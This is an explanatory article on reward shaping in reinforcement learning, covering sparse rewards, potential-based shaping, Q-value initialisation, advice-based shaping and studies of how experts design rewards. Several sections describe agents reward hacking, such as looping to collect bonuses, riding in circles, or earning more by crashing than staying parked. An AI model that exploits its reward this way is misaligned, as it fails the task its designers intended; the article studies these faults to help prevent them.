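# Reward shaping by experts in reinforcement learning, and ways to let other people supply the reward

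## What reward shaping is and what a designer has to know

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. After each action the program receives a number, called the reward, and over many attempts it learns to favour actions that bring more reward. Engineers use it to train programs that play games, control robots or answer questions. Reward shaping is the practice of adding rewards for partial progress when the reward for finishing the task comes too rarely to learn from. Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning*, trace the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who saw that a trainer can teach an animal by rewarding behaviour that gets progressively closer to what the trainer wants.

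The person who writes the extra rewards is normally a specialist, and a small example shows why.

### The vocabulary, on a ten-stage lock

Suppose a learner has to open a lock with ten stages. Each stage has a left and a right button, and only one of them is correct. A correct press moves the lock to the next stage, and a wrong press sends it back to the first. Ten correct presses in a row open the lock. The learner does not know the combination, which never changes.

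The learner is the *agent*. The *state* is the agent's situation, which here is the stage the lock has reached. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, which here is pressing one button. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "always press left" or "toss a coin at every stage". The *reward function* is the rule that gives the agent a number for each step. For now, it gives 1 for the press that opens the lock and 0 for every other press.

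What the agent learns to maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards over a run, with later rewards usually discounted. If the rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the return is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives γ two jobs: it keeps the sum finite when a run never ends, and it makes early rewards worth more than late ones. With γ = 0.99, an agent that opens the lock in ten presses has a return of 0.99⁹, about 0.91. An agent that slips on the fifth press and so needs fifteen has 0.99¹⁴, about 0.87. With γ = 1 the slip would cost nothing, because the agent could always start again and open the lock later. With γ = 0 only the very last press would have any value, and an agent at the first stage would have no reason to prefer either button.

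People also need a *task metric*, a measure of success that does not depend on how they train the agent. For the lock, the metric is whether it opens.

### Why a sparse reward is hard to learn from

The lock's reward is *sparse*, meaning it is zero at almost every step. Allievi, Stone and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observe that a reward that exactly matches the task metric is often sparse, since the metric may just be 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Designers therefore often train on a *dense* substitute, a reward that is informative at most steps.

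The sparse version makes the first reward hard to get. Until the lock has opened once, every press earns 0, so neither button looks better. Under ε-greedy, a common exploration rule, the agent takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random one otherwise, but here no action looks best. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that in a similar lock, an agent whose estimates all start at zero presses at random until it first succeeds.

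How long does that take? Write E(k) for the average number of presses that a random agent needs to get k correct ones in a row. It must first get k − 1 in a row, which takes E(k − 1) presses, and then press once more. Half the time that press is correct and the agent is done. The other half of the time it is back at the beginning with all of E(k) still ahead of it. So

E(k) = E(k − 1) + 1 + ½E(k), which rearranges to E(k) = 2E(k − 1) + 2.

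Starting from E(0) = 0, this gives 2, 6, 14 and 30 presses for one to four stages, and 2^(n+1) − 2 for n stages. The same formula gives the average number of coin tosses needed to get n heads in a row, and the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences lists its values as *A000918*. On average, a ten-stage lock takes 2,046 presses, or about 34 minutes at one press a second, and a twenty-stage lock takes 2,097,150 presses, or about 24 days.

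If the reward function is changed so that every correct press earns 1, the agent learns the answer for each stage the first time it tries a button there. If it remembers every answer, a wrong guess at stage k adds k presses: the wrong one and the k − 1 known ones needed to get back. The agent guesses wrong half the time, so the average total is n + n(n + 1)/4 presses, or 37.5 for ten stages and 125 for twenty. This total grows with the square of the number of stages, instead of doubling with each added stage as it did under the earlier reward.

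Researchers have built much harder locks to test exploration. In *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the lock has ten actions at each of a hundred steps, and random play finds the best reward with probability 10^−100. *ReversedQ* (2026) still uses a version of that lock, in which one branch ends in a reward of 0.25 and the other in a reward of 1, so an agent can settle for the smaller reward.

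The exponential figure describes an agent that explores blindly in a task with exactly one path to success, so it doesn't apply to all sparse rewards. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved that such problems become tractable if the designer simply penalizes the agent for every action. Their earlier analysis, *Exploration with and without a Map*, showed that the number of steps grows, in the worst case, with the cube of the number of states. Their agent keeps an estimated value for each action in each state, starting at zero. Because it has been penalized for the actions it has tried, untried ones look better, and it works its way through them. The proof assumes that the agent can tell the states apart and that each action always has the same effect.

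In practice, agents with neural networks often learn even when they explore at random. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL* (2023) sets out to explain why they succeed where worst-case theory predicts that learning would take exponentially long. Shaping is thus one remedy among several, and it appeals because it lets people give the agent knowledge they already have.

### What hand shaping asks of the designer

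Shaping replaces the reward R with R + F, where F is a function that the designer writes. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that putting human knowledge into an agent this way can take extensive engineering and expertise, and *LARG, Language-based Automatic Reward and Goal Generation* (2023) adds that designers must repeat the work by hand for each task. The expertise combines knowledge of the task, knowledge of the learner, and access to the code and its variables.

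**Knowledge of the task** means knowing which intermediate states are good. For the lock, that means knowing the combination, and a designer who knows it hardly needs an agent. Real tasks call for less exact knowledge. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite examples from simulated robot soccer, where designers have rewarded players for spreading out across the field and for tackling the ball on defence. Someone who knows soccer knows that both help, even though neither wins a match.

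Shaping a reward around a wrong belief about the task can be worse than not shaping it. *PC-PG* (2020) shows this with a lock of H steps whose rewards are deliberately misleading. The agent receives a penalty of 1/H for each move to a good state, but no penalty for moving to a dead state, from which it can never reach the prize. The penalties along the correct path total only 1, and the better of the two prizes at the end is worth 5. But the agent meets the penalties long before the prize, and the quickest way to avoid them is to go straight to a dead state.

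The designer also has to think of states that nobody intends the agent to visit, because a half-trained agent gets into states that a competent player never sees. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that a designer usually codes the reward function before learning starts, and that the function must give accurate values in any state the agent might reach.

**Knowledge of the learner** means knowing what the algorithm will do with the numbers: how rewards add up over a run, how discounting weighs them, and how large they are relative to one another. Someone can know the combination perfectly and still get this wrong. Suppose that the designer gives 1 for each correct press and a further 10 for opening the lock, which ends the run. That looks safe, since opening is worth as much as all the other rewards together. But the agent has an alternative. It can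 make nine correct presses, press the wrong button on purpose, return to the beginning and collect the same nine rewards again, for ever. Working out the discounted sums gives these returns:

| Discount factor | Open the lock | Nine correct presses and one wrong, repeated for ever |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| γ = 0.99 | 18.7 | 90.4 |

The best policy opens the lock when γ = 0.9 but never opens it when γ = 0.99, although the lock is the same in both rows. To get the lock opened at γ = 0.99, the designer would have to raise the prize from 10 to about 89. The designer can find the fault only by knowing about γ, which is a setting of the learning algorithm.

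This is a small case of *reward hacking*, earning high reward in a way that fails the task metric. Murphy gives a more familiar example, in which a soccer agent that earns reward for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of playing the match. Potential-based shaping, in which each added reward is a discounted difference between the scores of two successive states, removes the gain from such loops. Discounting can cause problems even without shaping, and Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* lists shaping and discounting as separate ways a reward can diverge from what people want.

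The effect of even a harmless-looking penalty for every action depends on the agent's initial estimates. The penalty encourages exploration because those estimates start at zero. If they started at −100 instead, with γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 1, a wrong first press would leave the lock at the first stage, and the agent's new estimate for that button would be −1 + 0.9 × (−100) = −91. The untried button would still be at −100, so the agent would prefer the button that had just failed and would keep pressing it forever unless random exploration led it to try the other one.

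Reward shaping also requires **access to the code and its variables**, which is easy to overlook. F is code that runs at every step, so someone must be able to edit it, and it can reward only what the program can detect. For example, a locksmith who hears a faint click after each correct press can recognise progress as well as any designer, but F cannot reward the click unless the software has a variable for it or someone fits a microphone and writes code to recognise the sound.

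The same problem arises with games and robots. Murphy gives the example of the instruction "shear the sheep to obtain wool" in the video game Minecraft. The designer may have no access to the game state behind the images, and even with access may find it hard to tell from a single moment whether the agent has followed the instruction, though a child watching the screen could tell.

### Who else could supply the reward

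A *specialist* knows the algorithm and can edit the reward code. A *lay trainer* teaches the agent without knowing the algorithm or editing the code. The research literature does not always use "non-expert" to mean a lay trainer. For example, Rosenfeld and colleagues recruited three experts and 48 non-experts for a study of how people speed up learning, and the non-experts were computer science students who wrote code. The researchers left the study of designers who cannot program to future work.

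Lay trainers who could neither write a reward function nor demonstrate a task may still be able to give useful feedback on attempts at it. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares them with sports coaches, who usually cannot perform at the athlete's level but whose feedback still helps the athlete.

The methods that try to use such people remove different parts of the specialist's burden, and they do so through four main forms of input:

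- *Scalar feedback* is a number or a good/bad signal that a person gives while watching the agent act. The person's eyes take the place of the variables that would detect progress.
- In a *comparison*, a person watches two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one, and so never has to decide how many points anything is worth.
- *Narration* is a sequence of suggestions in ordinary language for how to do the task, from which software produces intermediate rewards. The software must first link the words to states of the environment, a step called grounding.
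- With an *instruction to a language model*, a person describes the goal in words and the model writes the reward code or scores the agent's behaviour itself.

All of these still require knowledge of the task, since a person or a model must recognise progress. They also require knowledge of the learner. A trainer who says "good" need not know what γ is, but whoever builds the system has to decide whether "good" refers to the last action or the last ten, and whether the agent should add up such signals at all.

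## The circling bicycle and potential-based shaping

The lock agent that collects the same nine rewards for ever has a well-known precedent. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. The agent had to stay upright and steer towards a particular place at the same time, so they added a reward for driving towards the goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account of the result. In their first experiments they set no penalty for driving away from the goal, and the agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal, and the rest carried no penalty.

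The researchers were right that a cyclist who wants to reach a place should ride towards it, but they made a mistake in how the rewards added up over a run.

### A loop worth more than the goal

A path with three places, A, B and the goal, is enough to reproduce the mistake. A is two steps from the goal and B is one. Entering the goal gives a reward of 5 and ends the run, every other step gives 0, and γ is 0.95. An agent that starts at A and walks straight to the goal has a return of 0.95 × 5 = 4.75.

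Now the designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step closer to the goal. Walking straight there brings 1 for the step to B, then 1 + 5 for the step into the goal, so the return is 1 + 0.95 × 6 = 6.7. But the agent can also step from A to B, step back to A, and repeat. That earns 1 on every other step:

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²) ≈ 10.3

The best policy is now to walk back and forth forever. As with the lock, the size of the prize needed to prevent this depends on γ.

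An obvious repair is to subtract 1 for each step away from the goal, which nearly works. The loop is then worth 1 − γ + γ² − γ³ + … = 1/(1 + γ), or about 0.51. The total stays positive because each penalty comes one step after a bonus, so discounting makes it count for slightly less.

### The 1999 theorem

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published an exact repair in 1999. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its *potential*. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

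F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to a landscape over the states. The agent gains reward as it climbs and loses reward as it descends, so a walk that returns to its starting point gains nothing overall.

Suppose A and the goal have potential 0 and B has potential 1. The step from A to B earns 0.95 × 1 − 0 = 0.95, and the step back earns 0.95 × 0 − 1 = −1. Discounting the second reward by one step gives −0.95, so the loop earns exactly 0. The table compares the returns from A.

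| Extra reward | Walk to the goal | Go back and forth for ever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 | 0 |
| +1 for each step closer | 6.7 | 10.3 |
| Potentials of 0 at A and 1 at B | 4.75 | 0 |

The theorem generalises this result. Whatever scores the designer picks, the same policies are best under the shaped reward R + F as under R alone, a property called policy invariance.

The proof adds up the shaping rewards over a run that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on to s_N:

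[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁), and the next one takes γΦ(s₁) away. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later term, so the sum folds up like a telescope. All that remains is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the run never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, then γᴺΦ(s_N) goes to zero as N grows. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from a given state by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. The sum holds for every run, so it also holds on average when the agent's actions have random outcomes. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too.

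*Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (Zou, Ren and colleagues, 2019) states the theorem as a necessary and sufficient condition. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) explains that "necessary" means only shaping equivalent to the potential form is safe for a designer who assumes nothing about the task's own rewards or about what actions do. Course slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition that, without discounting, the shaping rewards around any cycle must add up to zero, since otherwise the agent in some task could gain by repeating the cycle for ever.

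A designer who knows the task may be able to use other bonuses safely. On the path above, a prize of 20 would make the crude +1 bonus harmless, because walking to the goal would earn 20.95 and looping would earn 10.3. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that any non-trivial environment has harmless shaping rewards outside the potential form they study.

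### Where a run stops

If a run does end, γᴺΦ(s_N) no longer vanishes, and it depends on where the agent chose to finish. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how this can break the guarantee. In its example, the agent can end the run in one of two states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. Without shaping, the agent should choose the second state. With shaping and γ = 0.95, the first state yields 950 and the second 109.5, so the agent should choose the first. The preference flips for every γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

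The fix is to treat the potential as zero wherever a run stops, so that the last step takes away whatever potential the agent had built up. Grześ had earlier suggested setting the final shaping *reward* to zero instead, but that doesn't work, because the potentials could be just as uneven one step before the end.

Training software often cuts a run off after a fixed number of steps, and the rule applies there as well. The state where the run stops needs a potential of zero for that run, although it keeps its ordinary potential in runs that pass through it. Whoever writes the training code should handle this, because someone who was only asked to score states would have no reason to think of it.

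### Choosing the scores

Policy invariance means that a badly chosen potential does not change which policies are optimal, but it does not ensure that the potential helps the agent learn. A constant potential satisfies the theorem but gives the agent no useful guidance. A potential that rises with distance from the goal also satisfies it, but sends the agent the wrong way until experience corrects it. Invariance also preserves any fault in the original reward. If a policy that is optimal under R scores badly on the task metric, it remains optimal under R + F.

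The best possible potential for a state is the highest return that the agent could get from there. On the path this is 4.75 for A and 5 for B. The agent then gets 0.95 × 5 − 4.75 = 0 for stepping from A to B, and 5 − 5 = 0 for stepping from B into the goal. For stepping back from B to A, it gets 0.95 × 4.75 − 5, which is about −0.49. Zou and colleagues prove that, in general, the best action in each state brings exactly 0 on average and every other action brings less, so the agent can recognise a mistake without waiting for the run to end.

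A designer who knew those returns would already have solved the task, so in practice designers estimate them. Klassen describes how Ng, Harada and Russell did this for a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step gave a reward of −1, and the agent's intended move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. They reasoned that a step makes about 0.8 squares of progress, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A square ten steps away had a potential of −12.5. They also tried a potential half that size.

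In a harder version, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential used the number of flags already collected to estimate how much of the trip remained. After two flags, for example, the estimate was half the trip.

Both estimates are sensible. To make them, the designer had to know which direction counts as progress, how often moves fail and the penalty for each step, and had to express progress in the same units as the return. Zou and colleagues propose learning a potential from a set of related tasks and reusing it on new ones, so that designers don't have to work it out by hand.

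### Scores as first guesses

Even a perfect potential can fail to help, and Wiewiora's result explains why. Many agents, like the one Koenig and Simmons studied, keep a table of estimated values, called *Q-values*, for the actions in each state. After each step, the agent nudges the estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus γ times the best estimate in the next state.

Wiewiora compares two such agents. One starts with ordinary estimates and receives potential-based shaping rewards. The other receives no shaping, but the designer adds Φ(s) to its initial estimate for every action in state s. If both have the same experiences, they make the same changes to their tables. On the path, with potentials of 0 at A and 1 at B and all other estimates at zero, both agents compute an error of 0.95 after the first step from A to B. This error comes from the shaping reward for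 the first agent and from the higher initial estimate for B for the second.

The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so any rule that only compares actions, such as ε-greedy, behaves identically for both agents. A fixed potential is therefore equivalent to a set of first guesses. Experience eventually overwrites them, so they can't spoil the final policy, but poor guesses can waste a lot of time. Wiewiora warns that guesses that are too low may bring back the exponentially long search of the sparse-reward lock.

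For an agent with a table, he suggests that the designer skip shaping and fill in the table directly. Potentials remain useful for an agent with a neural network, which has no table to fill in.

Müller and Kudenko examine how the potential should fit the agent's initial estimates. They gave an agent on a 25-by-25 grid the perfect potential, under which the best actions bring 0 and all others bring less. With initial estimates of 1 or −1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 training steps. With estimates of 0, it learned quickly but took longer to settle. Estimates slightly below 0 worked best.

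The reason is that when every estimate starts at Q₀, an action's estimate rises after the first try only if its shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. If estimates start at 1, even those of the best actions fall at first, so the agent has to try everything, possibly many times. The agent can get stuck on a poor action if estimates start at −1, as the lock agent did with estimates of −100.

Their remedy is to shift all the potentials by the same constant, which preserves their order. Lowering every potential by c adds (1 − γ)c to each shaping reward, except on the step that ends a run. Suppose a task gives a reward of −1 on every step, γ is 0.95 and the estimates start at 0. Lowering the potentials by 20 adds 1 to each shaping reward, which cancels the −1. The agent then receives a positive total reward when it makes progress and a negative one when it doesn't.

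Müller and Kudenko's experiments support the idea but also reveal a problem. They tested initial estimates of −1, 0 and 1 on a grid where only the goal gave a reward. For each estimate, only the matching shift led to the best policy within 250,000 steps. On a grid with a reward of −1 per step, agents with the matching shift either learned very quickly or did not learn at all. The problem arises because the potential is zero where a run stops. If every other potential is −20, ending a run anywhere adds 20 to the reward. Some agents kept returning to a spot where the software had once cut a run off at the 250-step limit, because stopping there had earned them the extra reward.

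They also tested two standard control tasks with neural networks. In Mountain Car, the agent must rock a car to climb out of a valley and receives a reward of −1 per step. The researchers used the car's speed as the potential, and the shift that cancelled the step penalty gave the best policies. In Cart Pole, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step that it keeps a pole balanced on a cart, and the researchers used the pole's angle as the potential. Shaping with a shift of zero or below worked better than learning without shaping, while positive shifts left the agent close to useless.

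The size of the potentials matters as well as their offset. If B on the path had a potential of 8, the step into the goal would give a reward of 5 − 8 = −3. Going to the goal would still be the best policy in the long run, but for an agent whose estimates started at 0, the first success would count as a punishment. Müller and Kudenko show that when the goal pays 1 and everything else pays 0, the potentials can differ by only 1 before problems like this appear.

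Discounting also causes trouble with small improvements. At γ = 0.95, moving from a potential of 10 to one of 10.5 gives a shaping reward of 0.95 × 10.5 − 10 = −0.025, which penalizes the agent for making progress. Müller and Kudenko avoid this by making potentials grow exponentially, so that each improvement is large relative to the last. All of these choices require knowledge of the learner rather than the task.

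### Turning any advice into a potential

People also tend to give advice about actions ("turn right here") and not scores for states. Wiewiora and two colleagues, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan, extended the theorem to this case in 2003 by letting the potential depend on the action a as well as the state:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a).

The sum still telescopes, but it leaves −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions. The agent therefore has to add Φ(s, a) back when it compares actions, or it may choose the wrong one.

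Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potential may also change during training. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is then γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s), where each state's potential uses its value from when the agent arrived there. The terms still cancel, but the shaping is no longer equivalent to choosing the agent's initial value estimates.

Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues combined both extensions in 2015 in an attempt to accept any advice at all. Suppose an adviser gives a reward E(s, a) for each action. The method looks for a potential whose shaping reward equals that advice:

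γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = E(s, a), which rearranges to Φ(s, a) = −E(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′).

This has the same form as the equation for a return in which each reward is −E, so the agent can learn Φ with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm while it learns the task. Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that if Φ started at zero everywhere, the agent would need no correction when choosing actions, and the shaping would not change its best policy.

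This is suspicious because, once Φ has settled, the shaping reward is the advice itself, and adding raw advice to the reward is what made the bicycle go in circles. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found the error in the proof. The shaped estimates differ from the true ones by the current value of Φ(s, a), not by its initial value, so starting Φ at zero removes the need for a correction only at the first step.

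The original tests used helpful advice. For example, on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal at the bottom right, the adviser gave 1 for every move right or down. Behboudian and colleagues reran that test and also found faster learning. They then built a grid of four squares with an adviser that gave 1 for moves away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the agent with converted advice never settled on the shortest route, even when the researchers made it explore more at the start. An agent without advice learned the route easily.

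Adding the current Φ back when choosing actions restored the guarantee, and the agent found the shortest route despite the bad adviser. But with a good adviser, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no adviser. When advice is always positive, Φ becomes more and more negative as the agent learns it. The agent then adds back a lower value than the one it used earlier to compute the shaping reward, so the correction discourages the actions that the adviser recommended.

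Behboudian and colleagues' own method, *policy invariant explicit shaping*, leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its ordinary estimates Q from the task's reward and learns Φ separately from the advice. When it picks an action, it chooses the one with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a),

where the minus sign is there because Φ adds up the advice with its sign reversed. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each run until it reaches 0. After that the adviser has no influence, and the agent can correct whatever bad habits the advice gave it. In the tests, this agent found the shortest route on the four-square grid even with the bad adviser. With good advice it learned faster than an agent without advice on the large grid and on a pole-balancing task.

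Someone still has to choose C, which sets how long the advice lasts. On the four-square grid, the researchers set C to 5 for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one, so the settings reflected what they already knew about the advice. With a real adviser, a specialist would have to guess. The advisers in these experiments were also short rules the researchers had written, so the results do not show how well the method works with a person who is inconsistent or stops paying attention.

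Forbes and colleagues tested the method on the much harder Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are extremely rare. The shaping reward was an automatic bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, with no human adviser. Neither fading the bonus out nor using either of two potential-based methods beat keeping the plain bonus, even though the plain bonus carries no guarantee. Their alternative lets the bonus depend on the agent's actions and changes the bonus only when it would otherwise alter which action is best under the game's own reward. They report better results than with the plain bonus, but in practice the method relies on the agent's own estimates to detect those cases.

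## How experts write rewards: driving papers and an observed study

Specialists have had a safe method for shaping rewards since 1999, but many do not use it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 in which researchers trained agents to drive. They were confident that 13 of the papers used reward shaping. Another two arguably did, and four did not.

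Most of the shaping rewarded habits of good drivers. Several papers penalized distance from the centre of the lane, one penalized any steering away from straight ahead, and another rewarded overtaking. These habits make sense on an ordinary road but can be wrong in some situations. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

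Knox and colleagues studied ten of the papers closely, often by writing to the researchers, and found shaping in eight. None of the eight separated the task's own reward from the shaping or discussed whether the shaping changed which policy was best. Only two acknowledged the shaping. One of these, on a racing game, noted that the reward kept the car in the middle of the track when a better line was available.

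### When crashing scores higher than staying parked

The review offers eight checks for a reward function, most of which a designer can make without training an agent. The first four detect faults in the reward: unsafe shaping, a ranking of drives that people would reject, too much tolerance of risk, and loopholes that trained agents exploit. The other four detect warning signs: an outcome that the reward leaves out, an outcome that it counts twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the problem.

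To check how each paper's reward ranks drives, the researchers compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Anyone would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten papers gave enough detail to add up the rewards, and in seven of those nine, the drive that ended in a crash had the higher return.

The reward from the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator, shows how this happens. It gave 1 for each metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 times the collision damage, which ran from 0 to 1. A car that covers 500 metres and then crashes earns about 500, while a parked car earns 0. A crash ends the run, so an agent that can drive safely earns more by doing so, but one that can't still earns more by driving until it crashes than by staying parked.

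The check on risk considers a chance of crashing instead of a certain crash. One of the two remaining rewards gave 1 for crossing an intersection, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step of a fifth of a second. A car that sits still until the 20-second time limit gets −1. A car that crosses safely nine times in ten averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, minus a small time penalty. Under this reward, crashing on one crossing in ten is therefore better than staying put.

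Knox and colleagues used the same method to estimate how often a car could crash before each reward scored not driving above driving. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would still score driving higher for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

These numbers are less alarming than they seem, because several of the agents drove only in simulators and one of the nine rewards was for the racing game. There is also an argument for small penalties, since an agent penalized too heavily for crashes early in training may learn never to move and so never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a reasonably good policy, or increase the penalty during training until it reaches its true value.

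For eight of the papers, the reward designers described their process, and all of them had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched it drive, and adjusted the weights or the terms until they were satisfied. This process would catch a car that drove in circles, but it is less likely to catch a fault that appears only on roads where nobody tested the agent.

### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

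In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. They then observed 30 people designing a reward for a small task called Hungry Thirsty.

The agent moves around a grid with food in one corner, water in another, and walls that block some moves. On each of 200 steps it can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only if it is at the food and not thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

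A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table shows the task metric written as a reward, next to the reward that one participant, P25, designed.

| State | Task metric as a reward | P25's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Fed but thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |

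Each participant had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings. The reward had to work wherever the food and water were. Participants had to train at least three agents, and they talked through their reasoning as they worked. They received $40, plus $10 if their final agent ranked among the top ten.

The researchers tested each final reward by computing the best policy under it and counting how often that policy kept the agent fed. This distinguishes a bad reward from an agent that hasn't learned yet. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right behaviour. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 16 participants (53%) had written a reward that failed to encode the task.

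The experts could have avoided this by using the task metric itself as the reward, since every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% of them shaped the reward anyway. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and only two kept their first.

### Why P25's agent never eats

P25 rated the states one at a time, giving 1 to the best state, being fed and not thirsty, and −1 to the worst, being hungry and thirsty. Of the two states in between, P25 thought being hungry but not thirsty was better. Booth and colleagues report that the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

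Some rough arithmetic shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids, and a drink always leaves the agent not thirsty. An agent that keeps drinking gets 0.3 per step. If it heads for the food instead, it has about a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of getting there before it becomes thirsty. If it arrives in time, it can eat for ten steps on average, becoming thirsty again on the last one, and then it has to walk back.

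| Stage | Steps | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry | 9 | 2.7 |
| Eat until thirsty | 10 | 8.65 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −9 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.3 |
| **Whole trip** | **29** | **2.65** |
| **Drinking for the same time** | **29** | **8.7** |

Even this lucky trip earns less than a third as much as drinking, and a trip on which the agent gets thirsty earns even less. But under the task metric, the trip is worth 10 and drinking is worth 0.

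The trouble comes from the gaps between the four numbers. Compared with staying at the water, a step spent fed and not thirsty gains 0.7, but a step spent hungry and thirsty loses 1.3. P25's ratings reflect how bad each state is for a moment, but not the nine bad steps that the agent must take after every meal. Subtracting the same amount from all four numbers to make the 0.3 negative would not help, because every run lasts 200 steps, so every policy would lose the same total.

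Distance also matters, because eating comes out slightly ahead by the same arithmetic if the food is only three steps away. Someone who tested P25's reward on an easy layout might see the agent eat and conclude that the reward was fine.

Most participants (83%) rated states in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up or that it matters how often the agent visits each state. P23 was among the 30% and saw that an agent could prefer collecting rewards at the water to looking for food. P23's reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0] in the order of the table, still failed when the food and water were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues note that earlier work had found the same short-sightedness in lay trainers.

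The study was limited to one toy task, and 29 of its 30 participants were students, including seven undergraduates. Participants counted as experts if they had done research with reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth. The layout changed at random each time a participant trained an agent. Only a third of the possible layouts put the food and water in opposite corners, so someone who trained three agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing such a layout. Professional engineers with more time might well do better, although publishing researchers seem to make similar mistakes in the driving papers.

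### Rewards that suit only one learner

A reward can describe the task correctly and still work badly with a learning algorithm other than the one used to design it. Booth and colleagues call this *overfitting*, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training data but fails on new data.

To measure it, they generated rewards for Hungry Thirsty by giving each of the four numbers one of nine values between −1 and 1. They removed combinations that obviously favoured endless drinking, which left 5,196 rewards. For each reward, they trained ten agents with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns a table of Q-values, and counted the steps on which the agents were fed during training. They then changed one setting, trained new agents and compared the two rankings of the rewards.

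They compared rankings with *Kendall's tau*, which is based on how many pairs of rewards are ranked in the same order under both settings. It is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Change of setting | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| γ from 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
| γ from 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| γ from 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |

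Ignoring ties, a value of 0.07 means that the two settings agree on about 54 pairs in every 100, barely better than a coin toss. (The learning rate is how far each new experience moves the agent's estimates.)

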